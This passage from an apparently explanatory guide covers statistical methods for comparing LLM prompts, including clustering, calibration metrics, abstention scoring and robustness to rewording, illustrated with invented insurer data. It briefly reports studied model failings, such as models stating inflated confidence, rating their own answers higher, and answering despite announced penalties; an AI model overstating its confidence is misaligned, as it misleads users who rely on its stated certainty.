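Here m is the number of questions per group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar results are within a group. It is 0 if the grouping makes no difference and 1 if all the results in a group are the same. When comparing two prompts, the team should calculate ρ from the differences between their results, because a document that is equally hard for both prompts doesn't distort the comparison.

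With five questions per document and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The insurer's margin of error grows by a factor of √1.8, from 2.0 to 2.7 points, and the interval becomes −0.2 to 5.2, so the gain would no longer be significant.

The team can also calculate a clustered standard error directly. It subtracts the average difference from each question's difference, adds up the results within each document, squares each document's total and adds up the squares. It then takes the square root of that sum and divides the root by the number of questions. Miller found that clustered standard errors were about three times as large as ordinary ones on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

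This method needs a fair number of groups. In Qiu's tests, a similar method, resampling whole templates, gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. When all 40 tasks in a coding test came from one software project, resampling projects never gave an interval that contained the true score. With few groups, it is better to estimate ρ from earlier results and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For average accuracy, the widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

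It isn't always obvious what counts as a group. Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups, which raised the number of unresolved gaps from four to six out of nine. For one pair of models, the required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621. But when Qiu grouped math problems by subject and difficulty, the design effect seemed to show strong grouping only until every test had the same mix of problems. If MMLU-Pro always covers the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, Kotawala's correction is probably too large.

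The insurer can apply the same rule to its own data. Flood, theft and fire are strata because every version of the test will cover those topics. The sampled documents or policyholders are groups, since another sample would contain different ones.

### Graded scores

McNemar's test only works when each result is either right or wrong, so it can't be used on fractional scores. These include a completeness score of 0.75 for a reply with three of four required facts, and averages over repeated runs.

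The paired bootstrap handles such scores:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats, and keep both prompts' scores for each question together.
2. Calculate the average difference between the prompts.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the questions come in groups, the team should draw whole groups instead. Kotawala recommends the paired bootstrap for graded scores, while Miller says bootstrapping is unnecessary unless the sampling or the metric is complicated. For a plain average over 1,000 questions, the two approaches should give almost the same interval.

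A permutation test provides a p-value. In each of thousands of rounds, the computer swaps the two prompts' scores on each question with 50% probability, then recalculates the average difference. The p-value is the share of rounds with a difference at least as large as the real one. Kübler and colleagues recommend this test over converting graded scores to passes and fails, because the conversion loses information.

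### The dispute over small tests

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. That is why the margin is 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many specialized tests are too small for this approximation.

If an assistant gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the estimated variance is zero, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which suits proportions in small samples, runs from about 84% to 100%.

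Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger with fewer questions, and also appeared in paired and grouped comparisons. The bootstrap did badly too, because resampling a small set can't show what is missing from it.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for a single score and Bayesian methods for many other cases. A Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible accuracies and updates it with the test results. It can also give the probability that one version is better, and people often misread a p-value as that probability. The probability depends on the starting assumptions, but Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals generally held up at least as well as intervals based on the normal approximation, even when those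 assumptions were wrong.

Arawjo's newer simulations support the warning about small samples, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. But Arawjo found that an existing Bayesian method for paired right-or-wrong results gets worse beyond about 125 items. The best method therefore depends on the size of the test, and Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses one automatically. It reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

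The dispute hardly matters for the insurer's main result. Miller's method assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works well with thousands, though they deliberately give no exact cutoff. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, the normal and exact versions of McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap all had false alarm rates within about 1 percentage point of the intended 5%. The insurer's p-values of 0.015 and 0.019 lead to the same decision.

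The objection matters more when the team splits the results into smaller groups. Of the 1,000 questions, perhaps 40 are about theft, and only four of those might be discordant. The normal formula would still produce an interval for the theft questions, but the team shouldn't trust it. The same goes for metrics that count rare events, such as abusive replies, because the test may find none.

### Whether the gain is large enough to matter

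A significant result means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, but the difference may still be too small to matter. With enough questions, a gain of 0.1 percentage points would be significant, even though it gives only one more right answer per 1,000 questions.

The team should decide on the smallest worthwhile gain before the test and compare the whole interval with it. Suppose the new prompt makes replies slower, and the insurer would accept the delay only for a gain of at least 2 points. The estimate of 2.5 is above that, but the interval starts at 0.5, so the team has good evidence that the new prompt is more accurate, but not that it is accurate enough to justify the delay. If the new prompt were no slower or more expensive and made nothing else worse, a gain of 0.5 points might be enough.

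Statistically significant gains in small tests also tend to be larger than the true gains. With 1,000 questions, the insurer's gain has to be about 2 points to reach significance. If the true gain were only 1 point, the test would usually miss it, and any significant gain it did find would be at least about twice the true one. A team that reports only its significant improvements will probably see many of them shrink in later tests.

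A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two prompts are equally good. If the interval for a change in accuracy runs from −4 to 3 points, accuracy may have fallen by as much as 4 points, which would be a serious loss. To show that a guardrail metric hasn't worsened, the team needs an interval that rules out any loss larger than the margin it set in advance.

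## Measuring calibration

The insurer's assistant gives a percentage with every answer, and a policyholder who reads "98% confident" probably won't phone to check. The new prompt gets more questions right, but the team also needs to know whether its percentages are as useful as the old prompt's. Model developers publish little that would help. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

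### Where a confidence figure comes from

An application can express confidence in at least four ways:

- **Token probabilities.** Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives a probability for the whole answer. Long answers get very small products, so people often use the geometric mean per token instead. Many providers hide these probabilities.
- **A stated percentage.** The prompt asks the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the number is just more generated text.
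- **Words.** Readers take "probably" or "I'm not certain" as signs of doubt. To score such phrases, somebody has to turn them into numbers.
- **Agreement between repeated answers.** If the assistant answers "30 days" in eight runs out of ten, its confidence is 80%. This takes ten times the computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated percentages, or the reverse. The insurer should test the stated percentage, since that is what policyholders see.

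### Expected calibration error

The usual metric is expected calibration error (ECE). The team sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the 1,000 held-out questions gave these invented results:

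| Prompt | Answers | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 500 | 98% | 95% |
| Old | 500 | 72% | 65% |
| New | 1,000 | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The old prompt is overconfident by 3 percentage points on half its answers and by 7 on the other half, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.05. The new prompt's ECE is 0.

The new prompt scores perfectly on this metric, but it gives every answer the same percentage, so the percentages can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Under the old prompt, 35% of the answers marked "72%" were wrong, compared with 5% of those marked "98%".

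### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the assistant states a confidence of c, the expected score is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when c equals p, so the assistant gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a metric with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE isn't one, because an assistant can also bring it to zero by always stating its overall accuracy.

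The old prompt's Brier score is 0.5 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.03²) + 0.5 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.07²), or 0.140. The new prompt's score is 0.825 × 0.175, or 0.144. The score got slightly worse even though accuracy and ECE both improved.

To see why, the team can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each confidence group's stated confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when stated confidence separates reliable answers from risky ones. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate. The split is exact here because all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence.

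| Prompt | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.0029 | 0.0225 | 0.1600 | 0.1404 |
| New | 0 | 0 | 0.1444 | 0.1444 |

The new prompt gained 0.0029 from better calibration and 0.0156 from higher accuracy, but it lost all 0.0225 of its resolution. The two Brier scores differ by only 0.004, and with 1,000 questions the margin of error on that difference is about ±0.013, so a team that looked only at the total could easily dismiss the change.

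### How well confidence ranks the answers

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) directly measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks them no better than chance.

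Under the old prompt, 475 of the 800 right answers have 98% confidence, and 175 of the 200 wrong answers have 72%. The right answer therefore has the higher confidence in 475/800 × 175/200, or 52%, of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Another 43% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.52 + 0.43/2, or about 0.73. Under the new prompt every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50. The old prompt's AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.03, so chance can't explain the drop.

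AUROC doesn't measure whether the percentages are right. If an assistant subtracted 40 points from every percentage, its AUROC would stay the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment for this reason. That seems too harsh for an application that passes doubtful questions to a person, because the ranking matters most there.

Bad percentages are also much easier to repair than a bad ranking. The insurer's software could display 95% whenever the old prompt gives 98%, and 65% whenever it gives 72%. ECE would fall to 0, the Brier score would improve to 0.1375 and AUROC would stay at 0.73. The team should estimate the replacement values on the development set and check them on held-out questions. This repair can't help the new prompt, which gives every answer the same percentage, because every answer would still share a single percentage after the replacement.

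Real models show a milder version of this problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their sampled answers. Training one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for good calibration lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC, because the model only moved its stated confidence among a few high values. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

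### Error against the share answered

Suppose the insurer wants the assistant to answer only the questions with the highest confidence scores and pass the rest to staff. The team can rank the answers by confidence, remove the least confident ones step by step, and plot the error rate among those that remain. The plot is often called a risk–coverage curve.

| Share of questions answered | Old prompt: wrong | New prompt: wrong |
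|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 17.5% |
| 75% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 17.5% |

Removing the least confident answers doesn't help the new prompt, because it gives every answer the same confidence and the removal is therefore random. The two curves cross where the application answers about 86% of questions. If staff can take more than about 14% of questions, the old prompt gives policyholders a lower error rate. If staff can take fewer, the new prompt does. The insurer therefore needs to know how many questions its staff can handle before choosing a prompt.

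A low error rate doesn't show that the assistant held back mostly incorrect answers, because it could have held back nearly all its answers. The team should therefore record the answer the assistant would have given to each question it passed on. If the old prompt passes on every question at 72% confidence, it catches 175 of the 200 errors (87.5%) but also withholds 325 of the 800 correct answers.

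### Bins and sample size

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose an assistant states 92% confidence on 500 answers and gets 98% of them right, then states 98% confidence on another 500 and gets 92% right. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall in the 90–100% bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is 0. With 20 equal bins, the two groups fall in different bins and ECE is 0.06.

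Dai and Wang (2026) show in *Beyond 0–100* how much the choice of bins can change a real model's ECE. For the same GPT-5.2 answers and stated confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ECE was 0.082 with ten bins, 0.102 with 20, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers.

Small samples also push ECE upward, because chance produces a gap in every bin and the gaps can't cancel out when ECE ignores their sign. If a perfectly calibrated assistant's answers are spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE will average about 0.07 with 200 answers and about 0.02 with 2,000. The new prompt's ECE is exactly 0 only because the numbers are invented. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant that gave the same confidence on 1,000 questions would typically score about 0.01.

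The insurer should use the same bins for both prompts. If the assistant states only a few different percentages, each can be its own bin. A table showing the number of answers and the share correct at each percentage is more informative than ECE and takes little more space. The paired bootstrap can give confidence intervals for changes in the Brier score and AUROC. It is less reliable for ECE because resampling adds to ECE's upward bias.

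### How the request changes the answer

Several experiments from 2026 show that a prompt can change a model's stated confidence without changing its answers. One factor is the confidence scale. Dai and Wang asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on three datasets, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78–92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

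A scale from 0 to 20 lowered ECE for all six models, for example from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dai and Wang recommend it as an alternative to the usual scale. However, much of the improvement may come from how the answers were binned. With equal numbers of answers per bin, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Their measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also improved for every model, though only from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2. A scale from 60 to 100 made the separation worse, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top.

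A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 18 points when the models gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The models rated every option of each multiple-choice question, including wrong ones they would never have picked, so the effect on an application's actual answers may be different.

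*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that three small open models were more miscalibrated when they solved a problem and rated their confidence in the same reply than when they were asked about confidence separately. Both papers suggest the same cheap test, in which the insurer sends the finished answer back in a second request, presents it as somebody else's, and asks how likely it is to be right. The insurer would have to check that this works with its own much larger model, and would pay for two requests per question.

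Rewording the instructions seems to matter less. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. It also tried ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answer kept its meaning, stated confidence typically varied by only 1 or 2 points on two datasets, SciQ and PopQA.

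Stated confidence also stays fairly stable when the answer changes. It differed by only 3 to 7 points more between runs whose answers had different meanings than between runs whose answers were equivalent. If the assistant answers "30 days" on one run and "60 days" on the next, it may therefore give nearly the same percentage both times, though at least one answer is wrong. Stated confidence may mostly reflect how hard the question looks. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues showed that a method that used only the question's difficulty could reach an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Good scores on all the usual metrics therefore don't prove that the confidence depends on the answer.

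The insurer should ask for confidence in the same words, on the same scale and at the same point in both prompts, unless that request is part of the change being tested. The new prompt's instruction to avoid hedging could by itself explain why every answer now gets the same confidence percentage.

### Scoring that rewards holding back

Accuracy scoring gives zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A later version of their argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

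Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and tell the model about it in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model therefore scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.

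*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule with smaller numbers, scoring a right answer 1 − t and a wrong one −t. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. The paper also notes that the rule creates an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately.

Kalai and colleagues think penalties that reflect real harm are impractical in a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the application. The insurer has only one application, so it can try to set such a penalty. If it decides that one wrong answer does as much harm as three right answers do good, the penalty is 3 and the threshold is 3/(1 + 3), or 75%.

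The table shows each prompt's total over the 1,000 questions if the software withholds every answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 800 | 825 |
| 50% | 1 | 600 | 650 |
| 75% | 3 | 400 | 300 |
| 90% | 9 | 250 | 0 |

At 75%, the old prompt answers only the 500 questions with the highest confidence and scores 475 − 3 × 25 = 400. The new prompt answers everything and scores 825 − 3 × 175 = 300. At 90%, the new prompt answers nothing. The new prompt is better when the penalty for mistakes is small, but the old one is better when it is large.

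The penalty for wrong answers can also change which of two models scores higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly ahead, but if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, it scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

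### Whether models hold back when told to

Telling a model that wrong answers will be penalized often doesn't make it decline when it is unsure. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose anything from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer and could decline without penalty. At a penalty of 100, it makes sense to answer only with at least 99% confidence. The models kept answering almost everything, and their stated confidence barely changed. Explicitly instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

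Scores improved when Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average score at penalties of 10 or more, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The rule can't work properly if the stated confidence is far too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an average stated confidence of 89% and an ECE of 0.50.

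At least one model, however, does use its confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B became more likely than not to decline once its confidence fell below about 39%. This natural threshold is much lower than an insurer would want. The model declined more often when the instructions set a higher one, although it gave its own confidence too little weight.

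How a prompt presents the choice between answering and abstaining may matter more than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that asked for the model's confidence, listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and announced the scoring. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. With those points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 70%.

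On PopQA, which asks about little-known facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions with no special instructions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. A simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain lowered the error rate further, to 22%, but the model then answered only 29% of the questions. Llama 3 8B answered just 0.2% with the same instruction.

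In a separate test of the point values, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers at about 42%. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 lowered it to 28.5%. Declining then earned 40 times as much as a right answer, so a model maximizing its score would have declined every question. GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of the right answers it could have given. It seems to have used the points as a rough guide to how careful to be, rather than calculating which choice would score highest.

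Applying a threshold to stated confidence outside the prompt worked about as well as the full prompt. When Zong and colleagues used stated confidence to select the same share of answers, 32% of GPT-5 mini's selected answers were wrong, compared with 36% under the full prompt. The full prompt did slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and clearly better for Llama 3 8B.

Developers could also train models to follow a stated threshold. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier researchers who failed at this blamed noise from training on many thresholds at once, and others argued that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every threshold. The insurer is unlikely to train its own model, so it should have the assistant give a confidence percentage with every answer and use ordinary code to withhold answers below the threshold. Staff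 can then change the threshold without rewriting the prompt, and the team can score the withheld answers too.

### Which metric to use

| Decision | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to show percentages to policyholders | Share right at each stated percentage, with ECE as a summary | A constant percentage can look perfect |
| Which of two prompts has better confidence overall | Brier score, split into its three parts | The total also improves when accuracy rises |
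| Which early drafts rank their answers well | AUROC | Ignores whether the percentages are right |
| How many questions to pass to staff | Error rate at the share the assistant will answer | Needs a realistic estimate of staff time |
| Whether to answer when a mistake has a known cost | Abstention score at the matching threshold | The result depends on the chosen cost |

The insurer's plan had only one guardrail for calibration, the gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, and the new prompt passes it with a perfect score. The team should add a second guardrail, such as the error rate among the most confident half of the answers, which rose from 5% to 17.5%. It could also add the old prompt's request for confidence to the new prompt and test the combination on fresh held-out questions. The new prompt's gain in accuracy may not depend on the wording that made its confidence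 percentages less varied.

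## Measuring robustness to wording and input errors

So far the insurer's team has tested both prompts with only one wording of each of its 1,000 questions. A policyholder who types "pipe burst am i coverd" should get the same answer as one who asks the same question in a full sentence, and a test with one wording can't show whether they do.

Robustness covers three separate questions:

- Do the answers stay right when users phrase things differently or mistype them? To test this, the team changes the users' messages and keeps the prompt fixed.
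- Do they stay right when a developer reformats the prompt, for example by adding a line break? Here the team changes the prompt's layout and keeps the users' messages fixed.
- Does the better prompt stay better when people start asking about other things? This depends on the mix of questions, not their wording.

The insurer should care most about users' wording, because it can freeze its prompt's layout but can't control how policyholders write.

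### Making variants

A variant is a changed version of a test question that should still have the same right answer. The team can change several things, and each can go wrong in its own way:

| Change | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | "Is a bursst pipe coverd?" | A typo in a date or an amount changes the question |
| Paraphrase | "Will you pay if a pipe bursts?" | "Will you pay for everything if a pipe bursts?" is a different question |
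| Order | The policyholder describes the damage before asking the question, not after | Moving "after the storm" can change which event came first |
| Format | The whole message is in capitals or on one line | Items in a list may run together |
| Language | The same question in Spanish | A translated insurance term may mean something else |

Changing the policyholder's name or dialect tests fairness instead.

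Typos in a test should resemble the ones people make. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generated them from each language's keyboard layout, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) studied mistakes specific to typing in Japanese. The number of typos should also be realistic. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, gave each word a 50% chance of a typo by default, which is far more than most policyholders make. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had GPT-4o imitate hurried users, with lowercase text, abbreviations and sentence fragments, which is probably closer to what the insurer receives.

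A language model can also write paraphrases, but Romanou and colleagues suggest that these may standardize the language and so be easier for the model being tested to answer. Real rewordings from the logs avoid this problem.

The variants then need checking. Romanou and colleagues accept a variant if the right answer is unchanged and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. A model judge rejected only five of 2,400 variants with typos, missing words, or split or merged words. In some of those five, the change had broken up a phrase such as "greater than".

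Rewriting a whole question is riskier. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a model rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models separately compared each rewrite with the original. This check removed 8% of them, leaving 262. *AlienBench* (2026), in which models invent alien creatures, included a rewording in which the creature had "evolved" on its planet, and a word like that could steer the answer.

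If the insurer wrote four variants of each question and 8% were faulty, 320 of the 4,000 variants would be bad test items. Instead of reading all 4,000, its claims handlers can check a random sample, plus every variant on which either prompt's result differed from that prompt's result on the original question.

### Four ways to score the variants

Suppose the team makes those four variants, so that each question has five wordings. The results are invented:

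| Wording | Old prompt right | New prompt right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 79% | 82% |
| Different order | 79% | 80% |
| Short and informal | 78% | 78% |
| Typos | 78% | 76% |
| Mean of all five | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Right on all five | 70% | 66% |

The team can summarize them in four ways:

- **Mean accuracy over variants** estimates how often a user gets a right answer if all the wordings are equally common. It rises by 0.9 points.
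- **Drop from the original** is accuracy on the original wording minus average accuracy on the others. It grows from 1.5 points to 3.5.
- **A low quantile** describes a bad wording without relying on the very worst. The 5% quantile is the accuracy that only the worst 5% of wordings fail to exceed. With just five wordings it is simply the lowest score, which falls from 78% to 76%.
- **Share right on every variant** counts a question only if the assistant answers all its wordings correctly. It falls from 70% to 66%.

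The last figure comes from 90 questions answered correctly in all five wordings only with the old prompt and 50 only with the new one. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001, and the 95% interval for the loss is 1.7 to 6.3 points. Any such calculation treats the five wordings of a question as one group.

Mean accuracy and the share right on every variant can move in opposite directions because mean accuracy counts every wrong reply, while the other measure counts each question with any wrong reply only once. The old prompt gives 1,060 wrong replies out of 5,000, spread over 300 questions, and the new prompt gives 1,015, spread over 340. A policyholder who asks once is therefore slightly more likely to get a right answer from the new prompt, if real messages resemble this mix of wordings. But the new prompt has more questions where the phrasing affects whether the answer is right, so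 somebody who rephrases a question to double-check the answer is more likely to get a contradiction.

The drop in accuracy from the original wording can mislead, because it grows whenever accuracy improves more on the original than on the variants. The new prompt averages 79.0% on the four variants and the old one 78.5%, yet the new prompt's drop is more than twice as large. The insurer's plan uses this drop as its robustness guardrail, but the share of test cases answered correctly on every variant is a better choice, because a gain on the original wording can't lower it.

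Some of these failures come from variation between identical runs, so the team should also run the original wording five times with each prompt for comparison. But wording also affects results. *When Stability Fails* (2026) used two similar prompts to ask models to pick 20 genes from the same table. Some picked very different genes under the two prompts, even though each prompt gave highly stable results when repeated.

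### Why both prompts need the same variants

Adding another wording cannot raise the share of questions an assistant answers correctly in every wording, because each one is another chance to fail. If the assistant had a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, it would answer all the wordings correctly for 77% of questions with five wordings each and 36% with 20. In practice the share falls more slowly, because the assistant tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions.

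The gap between the best and worst wording also grows with the number of wordings tested. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, estimated that going from 10 prompt formats to 20 would widen this gap by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. A score of 70% on five wordings therefore can't be compared with 66% on eight. The team needs to test both prompts on the same variants of the same questions, and should report how many variants it used.

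### Reformatting the prompt

Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing, separators and list numbering. When they tried ten formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The gap reached 76 points for Llama 2 13B. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Larger models still had large gaps, and a format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

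These models are now very old. The study matters mainly because it showed that comparing results in a single format can be misleading. Sclar and colleagues accept that a product developer can reasonably choose one format that works and keep it. Reformatting is still a useful way for the insurer to check where the new prompt's gain comes from. If the team reformats both prompts in the same ten ways and the new one scores higher only in its current layout, the gain may have little to do with the new instructions.

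Testing 100 layouts on 1,000 questions would take 100,000 replies per prompt. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a cheaper method called PromptEval:

1. Run a small sample of layout–question pairs, chosen so that every layout and every question appears about equally often.
2. Use the results to estimate how good each layout is and how hard each question is. In the simplest version, the probability p of a right answer follows log(p / (1 − p)) = quality of the layout − difficulty of the question.
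3. Predict the results of the pairs that weren't run, and combine them with the real results to estimate each layout's accuracy.
4. Sort the 100 estimates and read off the quantiles.

The method works because each reply gives information about both a layout and a question. Maia Polo and colleagues got accurate estimates with only as many replies as two to four ordinary tests would use, or roughly 2,000 to 4,000 for the insurer. The 5% and 95% quantiles take more data to estimate than the median. For consumer products, the researchers suggest using the 5% quantile to measure how well the model does for people who don't know how to write prompts.

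PromptEval estimates the average accuracy of each prompt layout. It isn't designed to estimate the share of questions the application answers correctly with every layout, which depends on whether it gets the same questions wrong across layouts.

Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Overall scores varied fairly little, but the gap between the best and worst templates within a single subject was typically around 10 points. Each subject has only about 250 questions, so gains and losses on individual questions cancel out less than they do across the whole benchmark. The insurer may see the same pattern if it scores theft or flood questions separately.

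### Typos and paraphrases in newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy loss in points.

| Change to the input | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to words, such as typos and extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters at the start and end | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
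| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group, so groups with more changes tend to look worse. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its results. Still, changes to words did the most damage to both models. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on three of these changes only from 2.8 points to 2.4. In two large open models, accuracy mostly kept falling as the number of typos increased. The insurer should therefore test messages with one typo separately from messages with five.

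Results from late 2026 are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable change in four models' decisions under its accepted paraphrases, but says this doesn't cover every possible rewording. In *AlienBench*, Claude Opus 5.5's average novelty score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across six wordings of the same request. Some of that range is chance, because there were only ten responses per wording, but small hints can also affect a model's response more when the request is open-ended.

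Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual questions with questions about opinions and values, using four families of open models. On average, 85% of a factual question's variants produced its most common answer, compared with 79% for the other questions. The insurer's complaint recommendations require more judgment than answers about deadlines, so they may also be less stable and worth testing with their own variants.

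On factual questions, paraphrases and spelling mistakes both scored 0.94, while changing the order of the answer options scored only 0.49. The last score may be too low, because Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to the original options but don't describe doing the same for shuffled options. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the right option would look inconsistent because that option's letter kept changing.

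### What accuracy misses in agents

Rabanser and colleagues have expanded the study behind Princeton's comment to NIST to cover 15 models. One of their twelve metrics measures an agent's consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. An agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36. The first agent's failures are much easier to find and fix.

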